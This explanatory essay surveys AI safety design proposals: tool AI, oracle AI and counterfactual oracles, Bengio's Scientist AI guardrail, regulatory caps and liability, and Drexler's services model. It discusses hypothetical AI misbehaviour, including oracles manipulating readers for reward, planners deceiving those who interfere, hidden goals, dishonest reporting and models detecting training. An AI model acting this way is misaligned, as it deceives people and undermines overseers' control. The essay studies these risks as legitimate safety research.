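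They agree with Gwern about the arrangement Karnofsky had in mind. They argue that if a person must approve every decision, the person usually becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe rival wins. But they regard this as an extreme form of oversight. A firm can instead audit a system before using it, monitor it and step in when it behaves oddly, restrict its access to what the task requires, and make its actions reversible. It can also install circuit breakers that halt the system when it crosses a safety threshold. These measures all reduce h in Amdahl's formula while leaving people in charge overall.

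"AI as Normal Technology" argues that firms would keep AI under control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Organisations also try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. A robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them as quickly as possible would be sent back for redesign long before anyone let it run a factory. The paper concedes that firms will always be tempted to hand over larger tasks entirely, but expects the added risk to discourage them.

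The same caution slows adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as estimates of criminal risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals tried a newer method, a sepsis detector from the medical software company Epic, which did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

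They also doubt that superhuman speed is worth much outside a few fields. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and people run the rest. This is a fair answer to the trading example, but Amdahl's law applies to money as well as time. If wages make up half the cost of a service, cheaper AI can at most halve the total while the staff remain, even in a business where speed doesn't matter.

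Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence on competition comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led the industry on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, while Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think the safety records helped cause these results. It is hard to be sure with so few companies, and regulators also affected the outcome by revoking Cruise's licence. The example also compares agents with each other, since Waymo's cars steer themselves without asking a passenger to approve each turn. Their success shows that a market can reward careful automation, which is compatible with Gwern's forecast that tools will lose.

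Their own counterexample is social media, where companies raced to make feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms and the market did little to restrain them. They explain the difference by how easily people can trace harm to a product. A car crash is easy to trace, but researchers still dispute what feeds do to society. An agent whose mistakes are hard to notice would be more like a feed. Their analysis excludes military AI, where Gwern saw some of the strongest pressure to remove people from decisions.

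The forum reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", though it accepts that the policy conclusions drawn from that view may be correct. It argues that gradual effects don't establish continuity with past technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer* pointed to an interview in which Narayanan described chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. Such a company could still technically meet the definition of tool AI if a person approved everything but no longer decided much. Neither Amdahl's law nor a rule requiring human approval would reveal the change.

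### Tool AI as a rule

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, accepts that commercial and national rivalry drives developers towards autonomous systems. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes changing those incentives by law. Because this version of tool AI is a proposal rather than a forecast, companies' preference for agents doesn't count against it.

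Aguirre wanted the law to keep developers away from full AGI, which he defined as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the highest human level. He counted what remains as Tool AI. That includes a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a very capable general system that only answers questions. It even includes a personal assistant that acts by itself across many tasks, provided its abilities are modest. Aguirre's category is thus much wider than Karnofsky's, and some of its members are agents. Yoshua Bengio's related proposal, Scientist AI, aims for a capable system with no goals at all.

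Four measures would enforce the boundary:

- **Accounting.** Developers would report the computing power they use to train and run large models.
- **Caps.** Governments would limit the total computation behind any model's output to 10²⁷ basic arithmetic operations at first, and its running speed to 10²⁰ operations a second.
- **Liability.** Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be responsible for harm whether or not anyone proved fault. Those who showed that a system was weak, narrow or passive would face ordinary liability.
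- **Licences.** More capable systems would need stronger evidence of safety, in some cases before development began.

Liability is the direct answer to Gwern's economic argument. Suppose autonomy adds $10 million a year to a product's profits and brings a 1% yearly chance of $2 billion in damage. The company gains by making the product autonomous if the public bears the damage, but if the company bears it, the expected cost is $20 million a year and the tool is the better investment. Liability stops working this way when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Aguirre therefore wanted some executives to be personally liable, and relied on caps and licences for the largest risks.

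Compliance with the caps is easier to check than whether a system meets a definition of autonomy, because few companies make the specialised chips. Security features in the chips could even require a regularly renewed licence to keep a model running. But a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as systems need less computation. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems improved at that rate, then after three years a fixed cap would allow performance that had originally needed about sixteen times as much computation.

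Aguirre also admits that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. Tallinn's "master" program of 2011 would have made Karnofsky's tool autonomous in this way. Aguirre suggests training models to be poor at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Another possible safeguard is to prove mathematically that a program has some property, such as that a person can shut it down. Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, who has worked on such proofs, both commented on the manuscript of *Keep The Future Human*. In the acknowledgements, Aguirre describes the essay as his own opinion, compatible with the Future of Life Institute's official position. He has since continued the case in a series, *A Better Path for AI*, which, according to the institute, calls for purpose-built tools with liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

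*LLMs as a planning overhang*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that predates Aguirre's essay, considered restricting agents while promoting language models as tools. It argued that the restriction would probably fail, because researchers love making things. Meanwhile, the tools would accumulate planning ability that the first serious agent could use at once. The post suggested that it might be safer to speed up work on agents and slow down tools that plan, so that agents would arrive while still weak. This is the opposite of Aguirre's advice, and it follows only if a ban has no chance of working. Limits on chips are meant to stop tools from accumulating that planning ability, although they would do little about models that already exist.

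Narayanan and Kapoor object to such controls for a different reason. They argue that keeping powerful AI in few hands concentrates power and leaves society less able to cope with misuse. Someone who shares their forecast will think Aguirre's caps have serious drawbacks and little benefit. Aguirre acknowledges that governments would gain great control over computing, but he prefers that to governments and AI companies merging around the most powerful systems.

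### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A US bill introduced in September 2026 comes close to these demands without adopting tool AI as its standard. The bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Concern about autonomy is part of the sponsors' motive, since Sanders asked whether people wanted a machine that "could act independently of human control" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

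Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by capability, as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that only answered questions would meet the first test if it answered them well enough, but Aguirre's liability scheme would offer the same system a safe harbour for being passive.

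The bill also forbids any system that shows one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) identifies two: the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. A system would need a good deal of autonomy to do either unaided, though neither trait is autonomy itself. The article does not establish whether autonomy is among the other four, and the sponsors' summary doesn't list the traits.

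Reason objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, since its sponsors say current models can do both things. In November, Casar proposed a narrower bill that would ban recursive self-improvement, the process behind I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Under it, companies could still sell agents for other purposes.

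## Why did oracle AI stay a research idea?

Researchers had been studying oracle AI for more than a decade when Aguirre suggested building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Bostrom had coined the name. In *Thinking inside the box*, he, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg looked to oracles because it was proving harder than expected to solve the more general problem of making a superintelligent machine safe when its goals might be flawed. An oracle would only answer questions, so its designers might not need to get its goals exactly right.

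The paper sketched an architecture for an oracle and examined ways to control one. Physical containment can restrict a machine's access to the world, but people still have to read an oracle's answers, which affect what they do. According to LessWrong, the paper also considered which questions were safe to ask and a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts a machine's goals so that it gains nothing by influencing a particular event. The paper concluded that an oracle was possibly safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous, which left developers without a design they could rely on.

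A chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares oracles with three other kinds of system. A genie carries out one command and waits for the next. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world. A tool, in Karnofsky's sense, isn't supposed to have goals, though people disagreed about whether that made it different from an oracle. Bostrom saw advantages in the oracle. Its designers could both contain it and shape its goals, while a sovereign has to act freely, so its safety depends on its goals alone. Even an oracle that nobody trusted could help with problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring a very large number.

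But an oracle would also give its operator great power, with little protection if the operator was foolish or corrupt. A sovereign with good goals could refuse a terrible request. Bostrom therefore didn't rank the oracle as the safest of the four, and left the choice to further research and the circumstances of the system's use.

### Answers that come true because people read them

An oracle can cause harm even if it never gives a false answer. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of a run, in which depositors all rush to withdraw their money. If a respected oracle forecasts a run publicly, frightened depositors raise the chance to 95%. A forecast of "run" will therefore be right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for "no run". If the designers reward the oracle only for accuracy, it does better by forecasting a run, and the bank probably fails.

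Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that publishing "10%" leaves the chance of a run at 10%, while publishing "95%" raises it to 95%. Either forecast would be exactly right about the odds. A common scoring method penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between it and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. When a forecast p is exactly right about the odds, its average penalty is p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% forecast. The oracle again does better by making a run nearly certain, because the outcome is then easier to predict.

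Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove this incentive. They made the pessimistic assumption that an oracle would be arbitrarily intelligent and would manipulate its users if that earned it more reward. Their "counterfactual oracle" earns reward only for answers that nobody reads:

1. **Ask.** People ask about something that an automatic system will be able to check later, such as a company's share price in three months.
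2. **Hide a few answers.** With a small probability, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. **Score the hidden answers.** After an erasure, the automatic system waits for the result and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.
4. **Release the others unscored.** Otherwise the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote.

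The reward is R = I × S(F, o). S measures how close the answer *o* came to the true value F, and I is 1 if the answer was erased before anyone read it and 0 otherwise. The reward is highest when *o* is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer.

Suppose the system hides one answer in a hundred about the bank. In those cases the chance of a run stays at 10% whatever the oracle wrote. A forecast of "no run" scores 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 on average, and a forecast of "run" scores 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. The oracle gains nothing by frightening depositors, as long as it can't manipulate the automatic scoring system.

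### What the counterfactual oracle costs

At that rate of erasure, the oracle learns nothing from 99 of every 100 answers, so it would take about a million questions to produce 10,000 training examples. A machine must also be able to settle the questions. If doctors want to know whether a treatment works, someone must test it in the erased cases without having seen the oracle's advice. People also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then base its answer on what they would do after reading the second's.

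A further drawback remains even when everything works. The answers predict what would happen if nobody read them, so they can be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the profits ranged from 25 down to 0. If the public saw it, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 when the network forecast 6. Training reduced the network's error to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

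A network trained on the published results could have forecast 10.5 for the same company and been exactly right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the forecast would also have inflated the company's profit. The counterfactual oracle loses that accuracy but gets no reward for influencing the result. This tradeoff is good when the forecast could ruin a bank, but less useful to an investor who wants to know next year's actual profit.

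Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that people already consider safe. It learns from every question, but it doesn't solve the bank's problem, because "run" and "no run" are already a list of only two answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke advised using it for questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. Answers that are safe individually may also be unsafe together. If people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, they have approved 32 messages, but two such messages can be combined in 1,024 ways that nobody has approved.

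Both designs make an oracle safer by making it less useful, and a company looking for a product had little reason to accept that trade-off. The chatbots that companies later sold to the public answer questions, but they came from language models trained to predict text and then to please users.

### Would a safe oracle stop anyone else?

Even a perfectly safe oracle would not stop other people from building agents. If nine laboratories built oracles and a tenth built a dangerous agent, the oracles would not make that agent any safer. If Gwern's argument about competition is right, the tenth laboratory would also make more money.

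This objection also applies to a safe agent, unless its owners are willing to use it to stop everyone else. The Singularity Institute came close to accepting this when it planned to build Friendly AI before a less careful project succeeded. Anyone unwilling to give one machine that much power needs another way to deal with the tenth laboratory, whichever safe design they prefer.

One reply is that an oracle could help researchers work out how to build safe agents. That would take time, so they would need a lead over their rivals, and they would also need a way to check the oracle's advice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) included this use in its proposal and added two more replies. A trustworthy predictor could check what other companies' agents were about to do and block dangerous actions. And if people could get many of AI's benefits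 without agents, governments might find it easier to agree on rules against the most dangerous agents.

Checking agents is the most practical of these because it doesn't require anyone to stop building them. But it protects people only from agents whose owners install the check, so it still needs law or commercial pressure to reach laboratories that wouldn't install it voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that technical measures would not be enough and also called for legislation and international treaties.

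### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award. He and his colleagues called their design Scientist AI and described it as similar to earlier oracles. Its world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. Its inference machine then uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question, given the question's context.

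Suppose the world model gives 70% weight to a theory on which a drug has a 90% chance of working, and 30% to a theory on which it has a 20% chance. The inference machine should then report 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Since only one answer is correct, the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the reader. In practice, a neural network would only approximate this calculation, but Bengio and colleagues expected more computing power to bring it closer to the correct result.

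The researchers who proposed Scientist AI considered it non-agentic because they thought dangerous agency required three things: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be very intelligent but have little ability to act and no goals. By a goal they meant a preference for one outcome over another. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts pictures and learns only to match its data has no goal, but it would acquire one if its designers gave double weight to mistakes about one kind of picture.

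Language models pose a difficulty here because they learn by imitating people, who have goals and sometimes lie. Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence such as "AI will never surpass humans" as something somebody wrote, and would separately estimate whether it was true. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compared the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

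Bengio and colleagues gave several reasons why goals would not develop anyway. The system would learn from a fixed set of data, receive no reward for anything that happened in the world, and keep no memory from one question to the next. It would also favor simple theories, which would count against hidden motives. Each additional bit in a theory's description halves its initial weight, so ten bits of secret instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the start. This argument applies better to the theories than to the neural network that approximates them, and Bengio and colleagues said the threat needed more research.

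They also conceded that a user could turn the system into an agent with something like Tallinn's "master" program. They proposed having a second copy of Scientist AI check questions and answers and block any that were too risky.

### LawZero and its money

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build the system. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn, who had doubted in 2011 that such a system could be free of hidden goals.

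By August 2025, LawZero had raised more than US$35 million and won a grant of undisclosed size from the Gates Foundation, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing parts of Scientist AI.

LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had made a far larger commitment in September 2026, of up to C$300 million. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) overstated this by listing the full amount as funding that LawZero had received. Even so, two governments had promised to support an approach closely related to oracle AI, on a scale several times larger than what LawZero had raised in its first summer.

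### The 2026 safety case

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., July 2026) gives a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Its central requirement is that training be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers may not reward a version of the predictor, or choose it over another, because of what happens after people use its answers. They may still record those events as data for a later training run.

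Separate code that people can audit controls how each prediction is used. Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, the code uses the predictor to estimate how much doing so would raise the odds of harm. If the chance of harm is 1% when an answer is withheld and 4% when it is released, releasing it raises the odds about fourfold. If the limit were a doubling of the odds, the code would withhold the answer.

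The safety argument concerns disasters that would require the predictor to underestimate harm many times in a coordinated way. If 20 checks stood in the way of a disaster and each failed independently 1% of the time, the chance of all 20 failing would be 1 in 10⁴⁰. Failures with a common cause, such as a hidden goal, would not be independent. So the argument depends on training not favouring predictors with such a cause. The paper expresses this as a bound:

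probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how far they depart from the ideal one. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion instead, the bound would be 1, which allows any probability. Bengio and colleagues argue that both R and C are small but have not measured them for a working system.

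The argument also does not cover harm from deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, agents that people build on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. It assumes that developers can reliably separate facts from claims in the training data, but the paper specifies what that process must achieve without supplying a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the team has proposed experiments to test them.

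Scientist AI differs from the older oracle mainly in how it is supposed to become safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke began with a machine that maximizes reward and arranged the rewards so that it would gain nothing from manipulation. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent the machine from developing preferences at all. Karnofsky had hoped his tool AI would lack preferences too, but he had no method for training it that way.

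The treatment of self-fulfilling answers has also changed. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues still suggested asking what would happen if the system's answer had no influence, much as the counterfactual oracle does. In the 2026 design, the predictor estimates the effect of publishing each possible answer. It would estimate that publishing "10%" leaves the bank with a 10% chance of a run and that publishing "95%" raises the chance to 95%. The auditable code would then choose between them using a human-written rule, such as preferring the less harmful result. Depositors would get a forecast that stayed accurate after they read it. The design still depends on someone writing a good rule, though other people can at least inspect it.

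### Doubts and results

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, a 2025 paper on filtering AI systems, questions the plan to use Scientist AI as a guardrail. It argues that a guardrail weaker than the AI it checks can't be reliable, while an equally capable one leaves little reason to use the other AI. Bengio and colleagues accept the first claim, since they require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. The second claim is less persuasive when a company already has an agent and wants to make it safer, though the company would then have to pay to run two very capable systems.

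Another difficulty is getting a machine to report what it has worked out, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which gives the system's own best guess. Developers can reward correct answers, but they can't directly see what an uninterpretable system believes. An agent trained this way may therefore become dishonest in situations its training didn't cover. The result concerns agents, so its relevance depends partly on whether Scientist AI avoids becoming one. Bengio and colleagues require the system to explain difficult predictions in sentences and to estimate the probability of each. They admit it might still hold beliefs it couldn't put into words.

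*AI Safety* (2026) accepts Scientist AI as one layer of protection and recommends adding partly independent checks. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, Scientist AI could estimate the likely consequences, while other controls checked for problems it had missed. This would reduce the damage from a flaw in Scientist AI, but only if the other controls didn't share it.

Evidence from a working system could settle some of these disputes, but LawZero's research page lists no test of a complete Scientist AI. Besides papers explaining the framework, it describes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. The researchers used two kinds of disturbance,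 one of which resembles a technique developers use in training, so they discussed whether a model might recognise when it is being trained. The experiment matters for safety testing, but it doesn't show that anyone can train a capable predictor without goals.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* from November 2026. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues had proposed adapting an existing language model for an early version and training the full system from scratch later. The early version would be quicker to build but offer weaker assurances, because it would start from a model that had learned by imitating people. BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* points out that even a working guardrail will help only if companies such as OpenAI and Google agree to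 use it.

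## How was the AI services model received?

Tool AI and oracle AI both required developers to give something up. A tool could not act, and a counterfactual oracle could learn only from answers that nobody read. Eric Drexler's AI services model required them to give up much less, because he thought developers could reach superintelligent abilities by continuing what they were already doing, without building a superintelligent agent.

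Drexler discussed AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee and told him to write up his ideas. In a 2018 talk, Drexler explained that people who tried to imagine advanced AI before it existed had started from humans, the intelligent systems they knew, and simplified them into rational agents. By the time he wrote up his ideas, people could instead look at working AI systems and ask where AI comes from and what it does.

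### How the model works

Drexler argued that AI comes from research and development, which consists of many fairly narrow technical tasks. An engineer chooses a problem, decides what kinds of program to search through, defines a measure of success and runs an optimisation method until it finds a program that scores well. By 2018, AI systems could outperform people at parts of this work, including designing some neural networks and choosing their training settings.

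Drexler expected developers to automate more and more of AI research and development. Suppose a program cuts the time needed to design a neural network from ten weeks to five. Developers use it to build a better design program, which cuts the time to two weeks, and so on. Drexler considered this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. Developers add the advances to a shared set of methods, so no program has to rewrite itself.

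This process produces a service, a system that performs some task in bounded time with bounded resources. Drexler's main example was translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and human motives, but it would still only turn one string of characters into another. It also wouldn't have to keep learning. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems, and an expert who stopped learning would still be an expert. Developers can train a translator, freeze it and use it for years.

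Drexler used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to limit the scope of his instrumental convergence thesis. If almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, a highly intelligent system can have a goal that expires in an hour. An AI system with an hour to translate a book gains nothing from a plan to acquire a data centre next month. Instrumental convergence would still apply to agents with lasting goals, but a system could be extremely capable without being such an agent.

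The services are general as a collection, though no single one is, because some of them develop new services. When a customer wants something that no existing service can do, a development service trains a new system or combines existing ones. Drexler told his audience that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose in CAIS as "general" does in AGI.

He also denied that a collection of services must behave like one big agent, even if each service is perfectly rational. A simple vote illustrates the point. Three services advise a hospital on whether to spend its money on drugs (D), surgery (S) or radiotherapy (R), and the hospital follows the majority:

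| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | S | R |
| B | S | R | D |
| C | R | D | S |

Services A and C prefer drugs to surgery, A and B prefer surgery to radiotherapy, and B and C prefer radiotherapy to drugs. A utility function for the whole group would need U(D) > U(S) > U(R) > U(D), which is impossible. The group's preferences are circular, like those of the traveller in Omohundro's argument. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to repair such a flaw in itself, but no single AI here has a reason to repair it. This removes one reason to expect that enough clever services would together form the agent in the agent picture, but it doesn't make the group safe, since Critch and Russell's production web causes harm without a shared goal.

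Drexler expected some AI services to be agents, such as self-driving cars, which plan and act. He forecast that superintelligent services would arrive before any AGI agent, meaning a single, self-modifying system with general abilities, and that such an agent would then offer "no compelling value". People could use the services to prepare defences before anyone built an AGI agent.

### Planning a cancer research programme

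Rohin Shah, the author of a newsletter on AI alignment, translated the model for the community in a summary published in January 2019. In the comments, he and Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, tried to work out what would happen if people used services for a large task. Shah proposed dividing the work between a service that thinks for an hour and returns a plan and another that carries out the plan's next step. Dai suggested trying this on a cure for cancer. A research institute might proceed as follows:

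1. The institute asks the plan maker for a ten-year programme. An hour later the service returns a plan and stops.
2. People at the institute read the plan. One service predicts which parts the public would object to, and another looks for flaws.
3. The plan executor takes the first step, such as testing 10,000 compounds on tumour cells, and stops.
4. The institute gives the results to the plan maker, which spends another hour revising the plan.

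Together, the two services could do work that seems to need a general agent, though each would run only briefly. Shah at first thought the combination would therefore have no instrumental goals, such as gaining power. Dai asked why limiting the planning service to an hour would stop it from proposing a plan that would wipe out humanity and deceive anyone likely to interfere. A ten-year plan benefits from money, influence and protection against cancellation, even if the service that wrote it ran for only an hour.

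Shah agreed that he had got this wrong. The instrumental goals were now "one level up", in the plan instead of in the service that wrote it. He still felt that this made them easier to deal with, but he couldn't fully explain why. The best reason is that the institute can read a plan and strike out a step, whereas nobody can easily read the intentions of a neural network. But Yudkowsky's objection to tool AI applies here too, because people may not understand a plan well enough to see what is wrong with it. The safeguard also depends entirely on step 2, which a developer in a hurry could skip. Dai imagined someone doing that by training the planner to write for a machine and connecting it directly to the executor.

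### Would one large system do better?

Shah accepted that services would come first but expected single systems to replace them. He argued that with enough data, computing power and model size, a system trained "end to end", from raw input to final result, would beat a collection of modules at any particular task. This had already happened in image recognition and language processing. The one remaining advantage of modular systems would be their better handling of situations unlike those in their training.

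Drexler replied by email that integrated systems only looked simpler. An agent that combines many skills must have some mechanism for doing so, even if it is hidden inside an opaque system, and developers could use the same mechanism to combine services. He also doubted that anyone could train a system end to end on everything, because "everything" is many different tasks. Organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct connections, so a system that kept them apart would lose little. Shah suspected that these fields seemed unconnected because human minds are limited, though he didn't know how to argue the point further.

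One commenter described a compromise in which a language service could supply a translator, a spelling corrector and several text classifiers, and learn from the mistakes of all of them. Shah largely agreed but expected the services to become harder for people to interpret as developers connected them more closely. This would weaken one of the model's main attractions, which was that people could tell what each service had learned.

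The blogger Scott Alexander was more sympathetic. In his *Book Review* (2019), he compared services to machines that replace human muscles. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job better than a person. Alexander called Drexler's position common sense, and it worried him that he hadn't thought of it while reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

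The comparison works best for skills that don't help one another, and Alexander was unsure how widely it applied. People planning a defence against nuclear attack have few past cases to learn from and rely on common sense drawn from many fields. Drexler thought a system with such broad knowledge could still be a service. Alexander also wondered whether training in simulated worlds would produce agents more easily than services, and whether a system that couldn't choose what to look at or think about would eventually fall behind, as Gwern had argued. Friends who read the review cited Gwern and Yudkowsky against Drexler's model, and Alexander ended the review without taking a side.

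Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had spent months discussing the model with Drexler. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argued that the model faces a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo gave his own essay as an example of work he couldn't see how to divide between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, draw on wide background knowledge and revise the impression as he went. An AI might develop useful internal divisions by itself during training, but people might not understand them. Ngo thought that calling those parts services would be like calling each lobe of the brain a service, and that the whole system could be as dangerous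 as any agent.

In the cancer programme, an institute that used thousands of weak services would need something to coordinate them. This overseer would have to understand the whole programme and follow it for years, so it would look much like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into services too. This answer is consistent but leaves open whether the divided overseer would be good enough to compete. Nate Soares of MIRI gave Drexler a similar reply, saying the services would either lack what is central to intelligence or contain enough of it in one place to recreate the whole alignment problem.

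### Why would nobody join the services together?

Dai's main objection concerned timing. Drexler wanted people to use superintelligent services for a period of "unopposed preparation" before the first AGI agents arrived. Dai asked why there would be such a period, since somebody could connect the services into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as they existed. A head start in taking over the world might be enough of a motive.

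In the report, Drexler said that AGI agents would require conceptual breakthroughs that services did not. Dai asked what those breakthroughs were, and Shah pointed him to several chapters. Dai found mostly arguments that agents wouldn't come earlier than services. He found little reason to think agents would come later, and preparation depended on whether they would. Shah thought long-term planning might be especially hard to produce with existing methods, but he agreed that the timing of agents was a crucial question and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

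Some of the disagreement came from definitions. A system that connected a plan maker to an executor and the internet would probably not count as an AGI agent in Drexler's sense, because its parts were trained separately and it had no permanent goal of its own. Shah thought the difference mattered because people could still inspect the plans passing between the parts. But Dai's question applies whatever the system is called, because if a few connected services can do as much damage as an agent, defenders have no more time to prepare than they would for an agent.

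Ngo raised a related worry about ordinary business. Suppose one AI system advises a company and another carries out the advice. If the chief executive can't improve on either, the company has little reason to keep the chief executive. It may end up with a single system that aims to maximise shareholder value, a goal with no natural limit. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

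Drexler expected people to keep the important decisions. In his 2018 talk he used military planning as a deliberately difficult case. Commanders do not want to give up their power or have a machine guess what they want, he said, and strategy develops slowly enough for them to choose. Services could offer them plans with different balances between harm to the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion. This argument is persuasive for people whose position is secure, but less so for a firm that is losing customers to an automated rival.

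Shah defended a version of Drexler's view, comparing a chief executive advised by AI to a driver who almost always follows Google Maps but checks that the road isn't closed. Ngo replied that the AI would then be doing the chief executive's job, and the human would be acting as a board of directors. Dai doubted that the safer services would arrive in time to protect society, because a narrow problem solver could produce a dangerous new technology, while predicting how that technology would disrupt society might take general reasoning.

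Ngo was less certain about the practical conclusion, but thought technical researchers should keep concentrating on agents even if services came first. For example, if agents brought a 50% risk of catastrophe and services a 5% risk, cutting the risk from agents by a tenth would remove five percentage points, while cutting the risk from services by nine tenths would remove only four and a half. If the two reductions are about equally difficult to achieve, a researcher could accept much of Drexler's forecast and keep working on agents.

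Ngo did see promise in CAIS as a research agenda because it raised questions about how systems made of bounded parts behave. Vojta Kovarik later compiled research problems for such an agenda. Shah thought the list, which ranged from unemployment and blackmail to system maintenance, was too broad to be mainly a task for AI researchers. CAIS also remained a point of comparison. For example, the essay *AGIs as collectives* distinguishes groups of cooperating AIs from both Drexler's linked services and a single AGI whose modules developers train together.

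### Why the report was hard to absorb

Drexler worked on the documents behind the report for about two years before publishing them. He got expert comments by presenting the ideas at OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, but people outside those circles had nothing to cite. Dai wrote three posts partly in response to a draft but didn't mention it, because it was circulating semi-privately and Drexler apparently didn't want its existence known. Dai was also disappointed that the final version gave human safety three short paragraphs, after Drexler had told him that two problems Dai had raised about it were "critically important".

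The published report was about 210 pages long. Drexler designed it for skimming, with headings that are complete claims and text that expands on them at several levels of detail. Alexander found that the claims all started to sound the same after a while. Shah read the report three or four times because he had so much trouble understanding it, and later told Dai that Drexler's arguments were in a different language from the community's usual one.

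Alexander's review was sympathetic but missed a central point of Drexler's report, so it gave readers a much tamer forecast. Alexander wrote that services would not improve themselves and that human researchers would still have to turn the services' results into new systems. He thought automating every part of AI research would be an odd project, unlikely to be anybody's first choice. Drexler, however, treats the step-by-step automation of that research as the main route to superintelligence and says it could become thorough.

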